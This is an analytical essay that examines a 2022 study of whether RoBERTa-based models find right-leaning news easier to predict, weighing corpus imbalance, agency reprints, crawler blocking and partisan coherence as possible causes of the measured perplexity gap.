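The researchers first removed pages that were not articles, using patterns in addresses and titles. Examples include addresses containing "video", "gallery" or "slideshow", and titles such as "weekly digest" and "photos of the week". Some of these pages would be very easy for a model to predict. A weekly digest, for instance, repeats the same headings every time, so an outlet that published many of them could get a lower pseudo-perplexity than it would from its articles alone.

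The researchers then removed near-duplicates. For each pair of pages, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and divided by the length of the longer text. If the result was below 0.1, they kept only the page with the earlier date. Under this rule, a 4,000-character story and an update that changes fewer than 400 characters count as one article. Without this rule, the first version could end up in the training data and the update among the test articles, and the model would be scoring text it had nearly memorised.

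The 2022 study compared pages only within each outlet. If Fox News and The Washington Times both ran the same Associated Press report, all three copies could stay in the corpus, with the AP's copy labelled centre and the other two labelled right. A model could then be trained on one copy and tested on another.

Removing non-political pages took more work, because many addresses don't reveal the subject. The researchers first collected examples from addresses that do. They found 400,462 political pages using words such as "politics" and "election", and 310,377 non-political ones using words such as "travel", "sports" and "music". They used these examples to train a simple statistical classifier on single words and adjacent pairs of words, then ran it on the remaining pages. They added the pages it classified with high confidence to the examples, bringing the totals to 957,424 political and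 987,898 non-political pages, and trained the final classifier on this larger set.

The final classifier was right on 783 of 888 pages that the researchers had labelled by hand, or 88.18%. This is good enough for assembling training data, but roughly one page in eight was misclassified. The researchers give no breakdown by outlet, so more non-political articles may have remained in the data for some outlets than for others. The choice of keywords could also have introduced a slant. "Science" was on the non-political list, so an article about climate policy in a newspaper's science section would have trained the classifier to treat such articles as non-political.

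The filter for foreign news was more lenient. If a page's web address contained a word such as "world", "europe" or "asia", the researchers searched the text for terms such as "United States" and the names of presidents, vice-presidents and secretaries of state since 2000. They removed the page only if none appeared, so a report on a French election that mentioned Obama once would pass this filter.

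Finally, they removed signs of which outlet had published an article. They replaced an outlet's mentions of itself with a mask symbol and listed sentences that appeared more than 100 times in that outlet, such as descriptions of regular contributors. If one of these sentences appeared in the first two or last two paragraphs of an article, they deleted the whole paragraph. In training, this makes it harder for a model to learn ideology by recognising the newspaper. It also helps the perplexity test. A model can fill in the blanks almost perfectly in a sentence it has seen hundreds of times, so an outlet that ended every article with the same 40 words would otherwise have an advantage unrelated to its politics.

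The cleaning leaves other signs of the outlet in place. It misses stock sentences in the middle of an article and those that the outlet used only 80 times, and no list of phrases can remove a newsroom's habits in attributing quotations or writing headlines. The mask symbols also create a small problem for scoring, because a randomly chosen test position may fall on a symbol that replaced an outlet's name, where there is no true word for the model to predict. Liu and colleagues do not mention whether they skipped these positions, but anyone repeating the test should skip them.

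### Matching articles on the same story

The researchers wanted POLITICS to learn how the two sides report the same events. Their example is Donald Trump's positive COVID-19 test. Daily Kos accused Trump of lying about when the result arrived, while The Washington Times and Breitbart quoted Trump thanking supporters and reporting good progress. The articles differ in vocabulary, but even more in which facts and quotations they include.

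To find such groups, the researchers took each article in the balanced corpus as a starting point and looked for its closest match in every other outlet. They compared only the headlines and first five sentences, using this score:

$$\text{similarity} = 0.4 \times \text{text similarity} + 0.6 \times \text{name similarity}$$

Text similarity measures how much vocabulary two articles share, with rarer words counting for more. Name similarity measures how much the people, places and organisations the two articles mention overlap. To match, two articles needed a score of at least 0.23, publication dates within three days of each other, and at least one shared name in the headline or first three sentences. A text similarity of 0.20 and a name similarity of 0.30 give a score of 0.26, which is high enough. If both were 0.20, the score would be 0.20 and the pair would fail.

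The researchers tested the method on 2,904 articles that people had already grouped into 1,316 stories. They added these to the corpus and checked how high the method ranked a correct match for each one. An article scored 1 if a correct match came first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. The average was 0.679. This may understate how well the method works, because only articles from the hand-made groups counted as correct. Ranking another article about the same event first counted as a mistake.

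The final collection has 1,060,512 groups, averaging 4.29 articles each. That makes about 4.5 million places for 2.3 million articles, so many articles belong to more than one group. The researchers also removed duplicates within each group, which would catch many of the agency reports that several outlets had reprinted. But they used the groups only for the part of the training that compares articles. The text for the fill-in-the-blank training and the test articles both came from the balanced corpus, so this second round of removal did not affect either.

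They also did not use the groups in the perplexity test. The left and right test articles may therefore cover different events, and one side could score lower because it wrote more about subjects that are easy to predict.

### Three versions of one model

All the models in the study start from RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers continued pretraining this model rather than training a new one from scratch because their corpus was only about 10 gigabytes, a sixteenth of RoBERTa's original training data. Their models therefore keep much of what RoBERTa had already learned.

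The simplest version, Random, continued RoBERTa's fill-in-the-blank training on the political articles, with 15% of the tokens in each article chosen at random for prediction. It shows the effect of simply training a model on more political news.

POLITICS also learned to fill in blanks, but its training chose the hidden tokens differently. Names and words expressing approval or disapproval each had a 30% chance of being hidden, and random tokens made up the rest of the 15% that were hidden. This was meant to focus training on the words that most often reveal a political position.

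In addition, POLITICS trained on comparisons between articles. RoBERTa turns each article into a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as a summary of its content. The ideology objective adjusts the model so that the vectors of two same-story articles from one side are closer together than those of two same-story articles from opposite sides:

$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\; d_{\text{same side}} - d_{\text{opposite side}} + 0.5\right)$$

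where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. Suppose two right-wing articles on a story are 0.9 apart and one of them is 1.1 from a left-wing article. The loss is then 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 0.3, and training changes the model to reduce it. If the left-wing article were 1.5 away, the loss would be zero and the model would need no change. Centre articles play no part in this objective, since each comparison uses only left and right.

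A model could reduce this loss by recognising the newspapers and ignoring what they wrote. The story objective makes that harder. It has the same form, with 1.0 in place of 0.5, but the article to push away comes from the same outlet and covers a different story. Both articles share a house style, so the model has to rely on the content. Filling in blanks makes up half of the total training loss, and the ideology and story objectives make up a quarter each.

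Each version trained for 2,500 steps of 2,048 articles, or 5.12 million articles in total, which is a little over two passes through the corpus. Training took 20 hours on eight graphics processors for POLITICS and less time for the others.

### The test and its result

Before training, the researchers had set aside 30,000 articles from the balanced corpus. They estimated pseudo-perplexity from 200 random tokens per article.

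Random had the lowest pseudo-perplexity overall, which is not surprising, since it trained only on filling in blanks in articles from the same outlets and years. Liu and colleagues suggest that POLITICS scored higher because its comparison objectives kept it from adapting too closely to partisan language. A simpler possible explanation is that POLITICS had less practice at filling in blanks, the skill the test measures. It alternated between filling in blanks and comparing articles, so if both kinds of update count towards the 2,500 steps, it spent fewer steps than Random on filling in blanks.

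Centre and right articles had lower pseudo-perplexity than left ones. The researchers plot the scores in a chart and describe only the direction of the difference in the text, not its size.

Their discussion also covers only Random and POLITICS and does not address whether RoBERTa had the same gap before any extra training. If unmodified RoBERTa already predicted right articles better, the cause would lie in its original pretraining or in the articles themselves. If the gap appeared only after the continued pretraining, something about that training would have to explain it. A gap in Random or POLITICS alone is compatible with both explanations, so it is weak evidence about what RoBERTa absorbed during its original pretraining. Scoring unmodified RoBERTa on the same tokens would be the first thing to add in a repeat of the study.

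The test articles were also not necessarily new to RoBERTa, even though they were left out of the continued pretraining. The model's original training data came largely from the web, and the researchers do not report checking whether it contained any of these articles.

The study provides good evidence that predicting political text and recognising ideology are different skills. The researchers trained each model further on labelled examples and tested it on six tasks that required identifying the ideology of speeches, news, comments or tweets. On a scale from 0 to 100, unmodified RoBERTa averaged 64.3, Random 64.6 and POLITICS 68.6. Random predicted the words of the news articles best, yet it was hardly better than unmodified RoBERTa at identifying a text's politics.

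### The researchers' explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that right-wing articles are easier to predict because Republicans have become more coherent and similar to one another than Democrats during the recent polarisation. They cite *Asymmetric Politics* by Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins and *Network Propaganda* by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts. If Republicans repeat the same arguments and phrases, a model trained on some right-wing articles can more easily fill in blanks in others.

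Balancing the corpus gives this explanation some support. Random and POLITICS were trained on almost equal numbers of left and right articles, so a shortage of left articles at that stage cannot have caused the gap. But the researchers could not balance RoBERTa's original training data, and the left articles in the balanced corpus still come in five house styles and the right articles in three.

Centre articles were also easier to predict than left ones, and similarity among Republicans doesn't explain the low scores of USA Today, the Associated Press and The Hill. Something else must lower the scores in the centre, perhaps the plain style of agency reports, and it could also lower them on the right.

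The researchers' explanation is about Republicans and Democrats, but the test articles come from journalists, who quote politicians of both parties. A Washington Times article may contain several paragraphs of Democratic senators' statements, and a New York Times article may be mostly about a Republican president. The explanation works only if right-leaning outlets share the coherence of the party they favour, either in their own writing or in whom they choose to quote.

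The researchers call the explanation a hypothesis in their results section but are more confident in the ethics statement at the end of the paper. There they write that POLITICS "is not designed to encode bias" and attribute the gap more to greater coherence among Republicans than to biased knowledge in the model. They report no test in between that would justify the stronger wording. The model's design is also poor evidence, because a model can learn patterns from its training data that nobody intended it to learn.

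### What the paper does not report

The researchers gave no error range or significance test for the perplexity gap, though for the 11 tasks on ideology and stance they averaged five runs, reported standard deviations and tested the differences for statistical significance. With thousands of articles on each side, the random choice of tokens is unlikely to have produced the gap, but retraining Random or POLITICS with the articles in a different order might change its size.

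Scores for individual outlets would have been more useful and required no extra computation. If the 30,000 articles have the same mix of outlets as the balanced corpus, with about 10,000 from each side, around 4,200 would be from Fox News, 1,300 from Daily Kos and 830 from CNN. If the articles' average losses have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error for CNN is about 0.014, or 1.4% of its pseudo-perplexity. That would be precise enough to show whether all five left outlets were hard to predict or one or two had raised the group's average.

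Several details of the scoring are missing as well:

- The number of test articles from each side and outlet.
- What the researchers did with articles longer than RoBERTa's 512-token limit.
- Whether they pooled all the tokens on a side or averaged the scores of individual articles.
- How they treated words that take several tokens. Kauf and Ivanova's correction came a year later, so the study probably used the original masking, which makes rare names look too predictable.

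The researchers also did not test their explanation. They could have measured how similar right articles are to one another without using a language model, or checked whether the gap widened over the two decades as the parties moved apart. They tested only models derived from RoBERTa-base, on English-language news from one country. Later work examined whether other models show similar gaps. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, for example, covers ten models and political texts in 37 languages.

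Other researchers can fill most of these gaps. Liu and colleagues have released the POLITICS model and provide BIGNEWS on request. Scoring 200 tokens in each of 30,000 articles requires little compute, since it takes 6 million passes through a model that is very small by current standards. Running the test once on unmodified RoBERTa and reporting results for all 11 outlets would answer the two most important questions the paper leaves open.

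## Why a gap can come from the corpora

Liu and colleagues attributed their gap to the way Republicans talk. The models' training text or the choice of test articles could have produced the same gap. A perplexity score can't separate these causes because it is based on a model's average loss on a body of text, which is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's divergence from the text. Entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model of the text. Divergence is the extra loss that results when the model's probabilities differ from those of the text.

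### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that one side's articles fill the blank in "The senator voted ___ the bill" with "for" 60% of the time and "against" 40%. A perfect model of those articles gives these same probabilities, and its average loss is 0.97 bits. (Bits use base-2 logarithms, and one bit equals 0.69 in the natural logarithms used so far.) A model that gives "for" 90% and "against" 10% does better when the word is "for" but much worse when it is "against", so its average loss is 1.42 bits. Both losses include the 0.97 bits of entropy in the articles' word choice, and the second model's divergence from the articles adds 0.45 bits.

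In general, let $c$ be the text around the blank, $p(x \mid c)$ the frequency with which the side's writers put token $x$ there, and $q(x \mid c)$ the model's probability for it. Then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\log_2 q(x\mid c)}_{\text{average loss}} = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\log_2 p(x\mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x\mid c)\log_2\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

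The terms containing $\log_2 p$ on the right cancel, which leaves the left-hand side. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the text's exactly.

Averaging over all the blanks in a side's articles gives the same split for the whole side, and pseudo-perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the total. The split requires only a valid probability distribution at each blank, which BERT and RoBERTa provide, so it holds even if their predictions don't combine into one distribution over whole texts. The entropy here is the average uncertainty about a token when all the others are visible. It is at most as high as the entropy for a left-to-right model, which sees only the earlier tokens.

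Two sides can get the same score for different reasons:

| | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Average loss (bits) | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Side B | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 9.8 |

The model fits side A better, but B's text is inherently easier to predict, so the two sides score the same. If the divergence were 0.3 bits on both sides, the model would fit both equally well, but B would score 8.6, or 13% lower than A. Neither equal scores nor a gap therefore shows whether the model fits both sides equally well.

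Jumelet and Zuidema could separate the entropy of their artificial text from the model's divergence because they knew the true probabilities behind the text. Their best masked model had a divergence of 0.15 bits per token. Nobody knows the entropy of text from Fox News or Daily Kos, so the two parts can't be separated in the same way for those sources.

Pretraining data affects a score mainly through divergence. The choice of test articles can affect both entropy and divergence, since it determines how varied the text is and how closely it resembles the training data. Entropy and divergence are also linked, because a model can learn more easily from a given number of articles when a side's writers repeat one another. A model may therefore have a lower divergence on one side even if its training data was perfectly balanced.

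### The news in RoBERTa's training data

All the models in the 2022 study started from RoBERTa, so they began with whatever balance of news RoBERTa had trained on. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes just over 160 gigabytes of training text. Nearly half of it, 76 gigabytes, is CC-News, a set of 63 million English news articles that the web archive Common Crawl collected between September 2016 and February 2019. Another 38 gigabytes is OpenWebText, a set of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Most of the rest is books, Wikipedia and other web text.

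The description of CC-News gives its size and dates but doesn't break it down by outlet or political side. The *Dataset Card for CC-News* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, says the articles come from news sites all over the world, so US partisan outlets supply only part of them. The Hugging Face version has 708,241 English articles, about 1% of the number RoBERTa's developers collected. Counting its web addresses by outlet would roughly show which US outlets Common Crawl visited most, though such a small version may not be representative.

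OpenWebText could favour one side more directly, because Reddit users chose its contents. If they shared The New York Times more often than Breitbart, RoBERTa would have been trained on more news from the left than from the right, and its divergence on left articles would be lower. Those articles would then be easier to predict, the opposite of the 2022 result.

### Political text in newer training data

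More recent corpora are easier to study because some developers publish them in full. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random samples from the training data of OLMo 2, an openly released language model, and used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 to classify each document as left, right or neutral. Of 299,915 documents from the main pretraining corpus, Dolma, Llama classified 12,790 (4.2%) as left and 4,644 (1.5%) as right. In a more heavily filtered corpus used for the last tenth of pretraining, the shares were 5.2% and 1.6%.

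The left and right documents also came from different sources. Among the most common web domains in Dolma, prominent news outlets supplied 11% of the left documents and 7% of the right ones, while blogs supplied 12% and 17%. In the filtered corpus, news outlets supplied 14% of the left documents and 1% of the right ones. The Guardian and HuffPost were the largest sources of left documents, with smaller contributions from The New York Times and The Washington Post. On the right, FreeRepublic and Townhall were more prominent than established publications such as *National Review*.

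This difference matters as much as the totals for a test on news articles. HuffPost and the two newspapers are three of the five left outlets in the 2022 study, so a model trained on Dolma would have been trained on a good deal of text from the left's test outlets. Training on a right-leaning blog post about theology does little to help a model predict a Fox News report on a Senate vote. The number of right documents therefore overstates how much right-leaning news the model was trained on.

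A later version of the paper covers more corpora, including RefinedWeb (used for the Falcon models), the Pile (used for Pythia) and those used for OLMo 3. In OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, Ceron and colleagues classified 3.84% of documents as left and 2.17% as right, so left documents still outnumber right ones, but by less than two to one. Some of the change from OLMo 2 may come from the method, since the later version replaced Llama with a combination of two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

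The four pretraining corpora also resemble one another. The researchers measured how far each one supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.93. Models trained on different web collections may therefore share the same tilt, so a similar perplexity gap in five models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

These percentages depend on how well the classifiers work. In a test on US news articles labelled by hand, Qwen3.5 found 51% of the left articles and 73% of the right ones, and Gemma 4 found 50% and 68%. The combined method counts a document as political if either model does, so it should miss fewer than either model alone. But if it also misses more left documents than right ones on the web, the left's true lead is larger than these percentages show.

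Errors in the other direction, where neutral documents are classified as political, could matter more. About 94% of Dolma 3 was classified as neutral, so even a low error rate on neutral documents can add many to a small category. If the classifiers wrongly put 1% of neutral documents on the right, those documents would make up more than two-fifths of the 2.17% classified as right. On the hand-labelled news, Qwen3.5 assigned a political side to about 10% of the neutral articles. The error rate must be much lower on the web as a whole, where most pages have nothing to do with politics, but the news test doesn't measure how much lower.

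The neutral category combines recipes and physics papers with balanced political reporting, so the study can't estimate how much centre news a model was trained on. The classifiers' instructions define the sides by US party positions and phrases such as "death tax" and "estate tax", so they are a poor fit for documents about Indian or British politics.

As a check that didn't rely on the classifiers' judgement of each document, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 news outlets, 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning. The last column below divides each side's total by its number of outlets, which the researchers did not do:

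| Corpus | Share from left outlets | Share from right outlets | Left-to-right ratio | Ratio per outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 1.34% | 0.22% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Dolmino 3 (filtered) | 0.10% | 0.02% | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The left leads in all three corpora, but much of its lead comes from having more outlets on the list. If the US has more left-leaning news sites of this kind, the full left-to-right ratio describes what a model trained on, but if the list omits many right-leaning sites, the ratio is too high.

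This evidence makes it unlikely that web text in general gives models more training on right-leaning than left-leaning text. If RoBERTa's data had a similar tilt, that alone would have made its divergence lower on left articles, and something else must have more than offset this to produce the 2022 gap. But RoBERTa's corpus is older and contains far more news than these collections, so its tilt could be different.

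### Outlets that block AI crawlers

The balance may be shifting because many publishers now refuse to let AI companies collect their pages. They usually do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that a site wants to keep out. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites research which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected these files.

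*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share stayed below 10%.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check and found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. But they found almost no difference between left and right when they sorted about 15,200 websites by audience, using the links that registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. By that measure, 7.3% of strongly left sites and 7.0% of strongly right sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of sites with more balanced audiences.

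The evidence that centrist outlets block AI crawlers the most is good, but the evidence that left-leaning outlets block them more than right-leaning ones is much weaker. Popularity complicates both comparisons. Among the thousand most visited websites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot, compared with only 13.4% of the top 100,000, and a rating site's list of right-leaning outlets may include many small ones that have never written a rule for it.

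For a perplexity test, the crawler policies that matter are those of the outlets that supply the articles. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of worlds biggest news websites now block AI training* checked whether 50 leading publishers blocked 11 AI crawlers. HuffPost, the Associated Press and The Hill blocked all 11, while Fox News allowed all of them. According to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), CNN and USA Today are among 20 publishers that have opted out of Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Washington Post allowed OpenAI's crawlers under a licensing deal but blocked other companies' crawlers.

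All of these outlets are in the 2022 corpus. Training data made up mainly of recently collected pages could therefore contain plenty of Fox News and little of CNN, HuffPost or the three centre outlets. This would raise a model's divergence on the left and the centre and make the right look easier to predict. The effect would also vary by developer, since a licensed newspaper may be in one company's data and missing from another's.

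Older collections reduce the effect, because a new robots.txt rule doesn't remove pages that a crawler has already saved. In FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web text, more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. Saved pages could still be removed, because the publishers' trade group has asked Common Crawl to honour requests to delete material from its archive.

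It is hard to say how much training data has already changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the strongly right share rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and the strongly left share from 18.9% to 22.4%. These are presumably shares of the text from rated sites, since they are far too large to be shares of all web text. By the audience measure, the left gained more after 2023, with a relative increase of 54.6% compared with 43.5% for the right. Both measures show growth in text from the extremes, but they differ on which side gained more, and neither shows that blocking was the cause.

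None of this can have affected the 2022 study, because RoBERTa's news collection ends in February 2019, more than four years before OpenAI announced that websites could block GPTBot.

### Articles per outlet in the 2022 corpus

After RoBERTa's original pretraining, Random and POLITICS trained further on a corpus with almost equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. The number of articles per outlet was far from equal. Liu and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their outlet counts:

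| Side | Articles | Outlets | Articles per outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 779,499 | 5 | 155,900 |
| Centre | 772,194 | 3 | 257,400 |
| Right | 779,859 | 3 | 260,000 |

The average left outlet had 40% fewer articles than the average right one. The centre had about as many per outlet as the right, and both were easier to predict than the left. Continued pretraining probably teaches a model each newsroom's habits, such as how it introduces a senator or words a correction. With fewer examples from each newsroom, the model would learn those habits less well, and its divergence would be higher.

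Having more outlets hardly changes the entropy. If a left-to-right model had to work out which of five equally likely outlets wrote a 500-token article, instead of which of three, it would face at most 0.74 extra bits over the whole article, which would raise perplexity by about 0.1%. If the number of outlets matters, it is because of how much the model learned about each one.

The number of articles per outlet varies widely around these averages, but allowing for this doesn't change the pattern. If the test articles have the same mix of outlets as the corpus, the typical left test article comes from an outlet with about 182,500 articles, compared with about 273,200 for the centre and 270,300 for the right.

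If this explanation is right, CNN, with 64,988 articles, should be the hardest left outlet to predict, other things being equal, and HuffPost, with 241,417, the easiest. HuffPost should also score about the same as The Washington Times, which has 243,181. If The Washington Times turned out to be much easier to predict than HuffPost, the number of articles could not explain the difference.

The effect may be small, because much of what a model learns from The New York Times also helps with The Washington Post. It applies only to models that trained further on this corpus, so it could not explain a gap in unmodified RoBERTa.

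### Agency reports

Differences may not all come from the training data, because one side's test articles may be harder for the model to predict. One reason is wire copy, the reports that news agencies supply to other outlets. An Associated Press report that Fox News or HuffPost reprints gets that outlet's label, even though the outlet's newsroom didn't write it.

Agency reports are usually plain and follow a fixed structure, so their entropy is probably low. This would lower pseudo-perplexity most for the centre, and then for whichever side reprints more of them. Suppose reprints have an average loss of 1.2 in natural logarithms and other articles 1.5, and that reprints make up 10% of the right's test articles but 3% of the left's. The average loss would be 1.470 for the right and 1.491 for the left, so the right's pseudo-perplexity would be about 2% lower even though both sides' other articles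 have the same average loss.

If right-leaning outlets run more agency copy, that could help explain why both the centre and the right have low scores. But The New York Times, The Washington Post and HuffPost have also published agency reports, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many reprints each outlet contributed.

Reprints can also put test articles into the training data, because the researchers removed duplicates only within each outlet. They kept 98% of the Associated Press's articles when balancing the sides and set aside only 1.3% of the balanced corpus for testing. If they had collected the original of a reprinted test article, it therefore had about a 97% chance of being in the training data. The model would have been trained on it only about twice, with 15% of the tokens selected for prediction each time, so a model as small as RoBERTa-base probably memorised little of it.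 The predictability of agency prose seems the more likely cause of a large effect.

### Test articles already seen in pretraining

RoBERTa may also have been trained on some test articles before the study began. The 2022 corpus and CC-News both draw on Common Crawl. The researchers' articles span 258 months, 30 of which overlap with CC-News. If the articles were spread evenly over time, about 3,500 of the 30,000 test articles would come from those months. Any of them could be in RoBERTa's original training data, as could older articles that Reddit users had linked to.

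Entropy is the lowest average loss a model can achieve on new text from a source, but its loss on an article it has memorised can be lower. If RoBERTa had memorised 5% of the right's test articles well enough to cut their loss from 1.5 to 1.0, the right's pseudo-perplexity would fall by about 2.5%.

The test can favour whichever side's articles the model saw more of in training. Heavy sharing of mainstream newspapers on Reddit would favour the left, and better coverage of Fox News in CC-News would favour the right. For models trained on recent web collections, crawler restrictions are more likely to favour the right, because right-leaning articles may be easier to collect.

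### Length, subject and date

Article length probably works against the 2022 result. Based on the outlet counts and mean lengths, left articles average about 714 words, right articles 618 and centre articles 538. The extra context should make tokens in left articles easier to predict, though the advantage would be limited if the researchers cut test articles at 512 tokens, as they did in training.

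But article length often varies with genre. The Hill, whose articles average 426 words, publishes many short reports on votes and statements, while longer pieces are more likely to include scenes, interviews and background. Short reports could be easier to predict because their content is more routine, even though they give the model less context. That would lower pseudo-perplexity for the centre, and perhaps for the right, since Breitbart and The Washington Times also run short articles.

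Subject matter can produce a gap in the same way. Poll stories all contain the same few kinds of sentence, while a report from a factory town is harder to predict. A side that publishes more poll stories would look more predictable, even if both sides wrote about polls the same way.

There is some evidence that the two sides' subjects affect how easy their text is to predict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that appeared in the same sentence unusually often on strongly partisan websites. The right's pairs included "President" with "Trump", "Fox" with "News" and "Supreme" with "Court". When such words are next to each other, a masked model can easily recover one from the other. The left's pairs included similar ones, such as "climate" with "change", but also looser ones, such as "grants" with "NIH" and "student" with "Yale". This suggests a small advantage for the right, though the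 pairs come from a wide range of websites, few of which resemble the newspapers in the 2022 study.

Ceron and colleagues found that most of the twenty largest topics among Dolma 3's political documents appeared on both sides, with four only on the left's list and four only on the right's. The right's four included net neutrality and Christianity. But two sets of articles can share a topic without being equally predictable. The earlier version of the paper describes climate documents on the left as stressing urgency and scientific authority, and those on the right as stressing economic stability and doubts about regulation. A reader might reasonably count that difference as political language, which the test is supposed to measure, but treat a difference in the number of climate articles as a nuisance.

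An article's date affects its pseudo-perplexity because political vocabulary changes. RoBERTa's news training data covers the 2016 election and the first half of Donald Trump's first term, so names and disputes from those years should be relatively easy for the model to predict. Breitbart supplies 26% of the right's articles and Daily Kos 13% of the left's, and both outlets' articles start only in 2009. The right's articles may therefore be more recent on average, which would lower their pseudo-perplexity, but the other outlets' output by year could reverse this.

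Articles from 2020 and 2021 would have the opposite effect. RoBERTa finished training before the word "COVID-19" existed, so it should predict pandemic coverage poorly, and the side that published more of it would get a higher score. Random and POLITICS were trained further on articles up to June 2021 and could have learned the new vocabulary. If the gap shrank or reversed between RoBERTa and Random, the dates of the articles could therefore be the cause, even if neither side's politics had become easier to predict.

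## Whether right-leaning discourse is more coherent

Liu and colleagues suspected that right-leaning text has lower entropy because Republicans are more coherent, though unequal corpora could produce the whole gap. They cited two books, one on the parties and one on the media, which cover who agrees with whom and which outlets people read together. Inferring from this that right-leaning sentences are more predictable takes several more steps.

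### Four meanings of coherence

A political side can be coherent in at least four ways:

- Its members agree on policy.
- Its politicians and commentators repeat the same talking points.
- Its news outlets resemble one another in their subjects, writers or style.
- Its wording is predictable, meaning that the surrounding text leaves few plausible choices for each word.

Perplexity is calculated only from token probabilities, so it directly measures only how predictable the wording is. Agreement, shared talking points and similarity between outlets can lower it only by changing which words people write, and they may not do so. For example, ten columnists who all want lower taxes may each argue for them differently, while two local papers that support rival football teams may print almost identical match reports.

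Agreement on policy has surprisingly little effect by itself. If $T$ is the text of an article and $S$ the position it takes on some issue, then

$$H(T) \le H(S) + H(T \mid S)$$

where $H(T)$ is the entropy of the whole article, $H(S)$ the uncertainty about its position, and $H(T \mid S)$ the entropy that remains once the position is known. If half of a side's writers support a trade deal and half oppose it, $H(S)$ is 1 bit. If they all support it, $H(S)$ is zero. As long as articles for and against the deal are otherwise equally predictable, unanimity saves at most 1 bit over the entire article. In a 500-token article, that is 0.002 bits per token, which lowers perplexity by about 0.14%. Even ten separate disagreements of this kind add at most 1.4%. This limit applies to left-to-right models. A masked model can usually infer the position from the rest of the article, so it should gain even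 less from unanimity.

Neither the number of outlets nor the resemblance between them changes the entropy much by itself. The right would have clearly lower entropy only if the prose within individual right-leaning outlets were more routine. Resemblance could affect divergence more, because if Breitbart writes like Fox News, training a model on one helps it predict the other.

Talking points are most likely to affect the score because they can involve specific wording. But they would create a difference between the two sides only if writers repeated that wording and not just the argument, the phrases filled a noticeable share of each article, and the other side used fewer of them, even counting quotations from its opponents. In the earlier example, 20 slogan tokens in a 500-token article lowered pseudo-perplexity by 6%. If one side used only five more such tokens per article than the other,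 the difference would be 1.5%.

### Ideological Republicans and group-interest Democrats

Grossmann and Hopkins argue in *Ideological Republicans and Group Interest Democrats*, and again in their later book *Asymmetric Politics* (2016), that the Republican Party is the agent of an ideological movement whose supporters value doctrinal purity, while the Democratic Party is a coalition of social groups that want specific things from government. Public opinion reinforces the difference, because Americans tend to favour left-of-centre positions on specific policies but smaller government in general. In an interview with Boston College, Hopkins added that many ordinary Democrats see their party as the one that speaks for their own social group, and that this leads to very different campaign strategies.

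This could plausibly affect language. A movement can defend every bill with the same few principles, such as liberty and limited government, while a coalition has to discuss pensions with one group and policing with another, so its vocabulary might be wider. But a coalition can also repeat itself, for example by listing the same groups in every speech, so the thesis doesn't settle which party's language is easier to predict.

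Survey evidence on how people think about ideology supports the thesis. Using surveys from single years, surveys over time and experiments, Lelkes and Sniderman (2014), in *The Ideological Asymmetry of the American Party System*, found Republicans far more aware of ideology and more oriented towards it than Democrats. Good Authority's summary of their results, *Democrats policies are more popular but Republicans are more ideologically unified*, reports that Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to support their party's ideological policies and more than twice as likely to give ideological reasons for supporting the party. The difference in labels has lasted. In a 2022 survey, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative and 58% of Democrats called themselves liberal, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Republicans More Conservative Than Democrats Are Liberal*.

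Results differ when surveys ask about particular issues. For *Political Polarization in the American Public*, Pew Research Center (2014) interviewed 10,013 adults by telephone. It classified 38% of politically engaged Democrats as consistently liberal and 33% of politically engaged Republicans as consistently conservative. In 1994, the figures were 8% and 23%. The Republican figure fell to 10% around 2004, so it is hard to treat Republican unity as constant over the 21 years of the 2022 corpus.

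In an article for the Center for Politics, political scientist Alan Abramowitz reported a similar change in national election surveys. He compared the share of Democratic voters who took the liberal position with the share of Republican voters who took the conservative one on five questions, including one about ideological identity. The Republican share was much higher in 2012. By 2020, the Democratic share had risen by an average of more than 20 percentage points, and the two were almost equal. Democrats were still somewhat less likely to call themselves liberal than Republicans were to call themselves conservative, but they had matched or passed Republicans on some issues, such as abortion.

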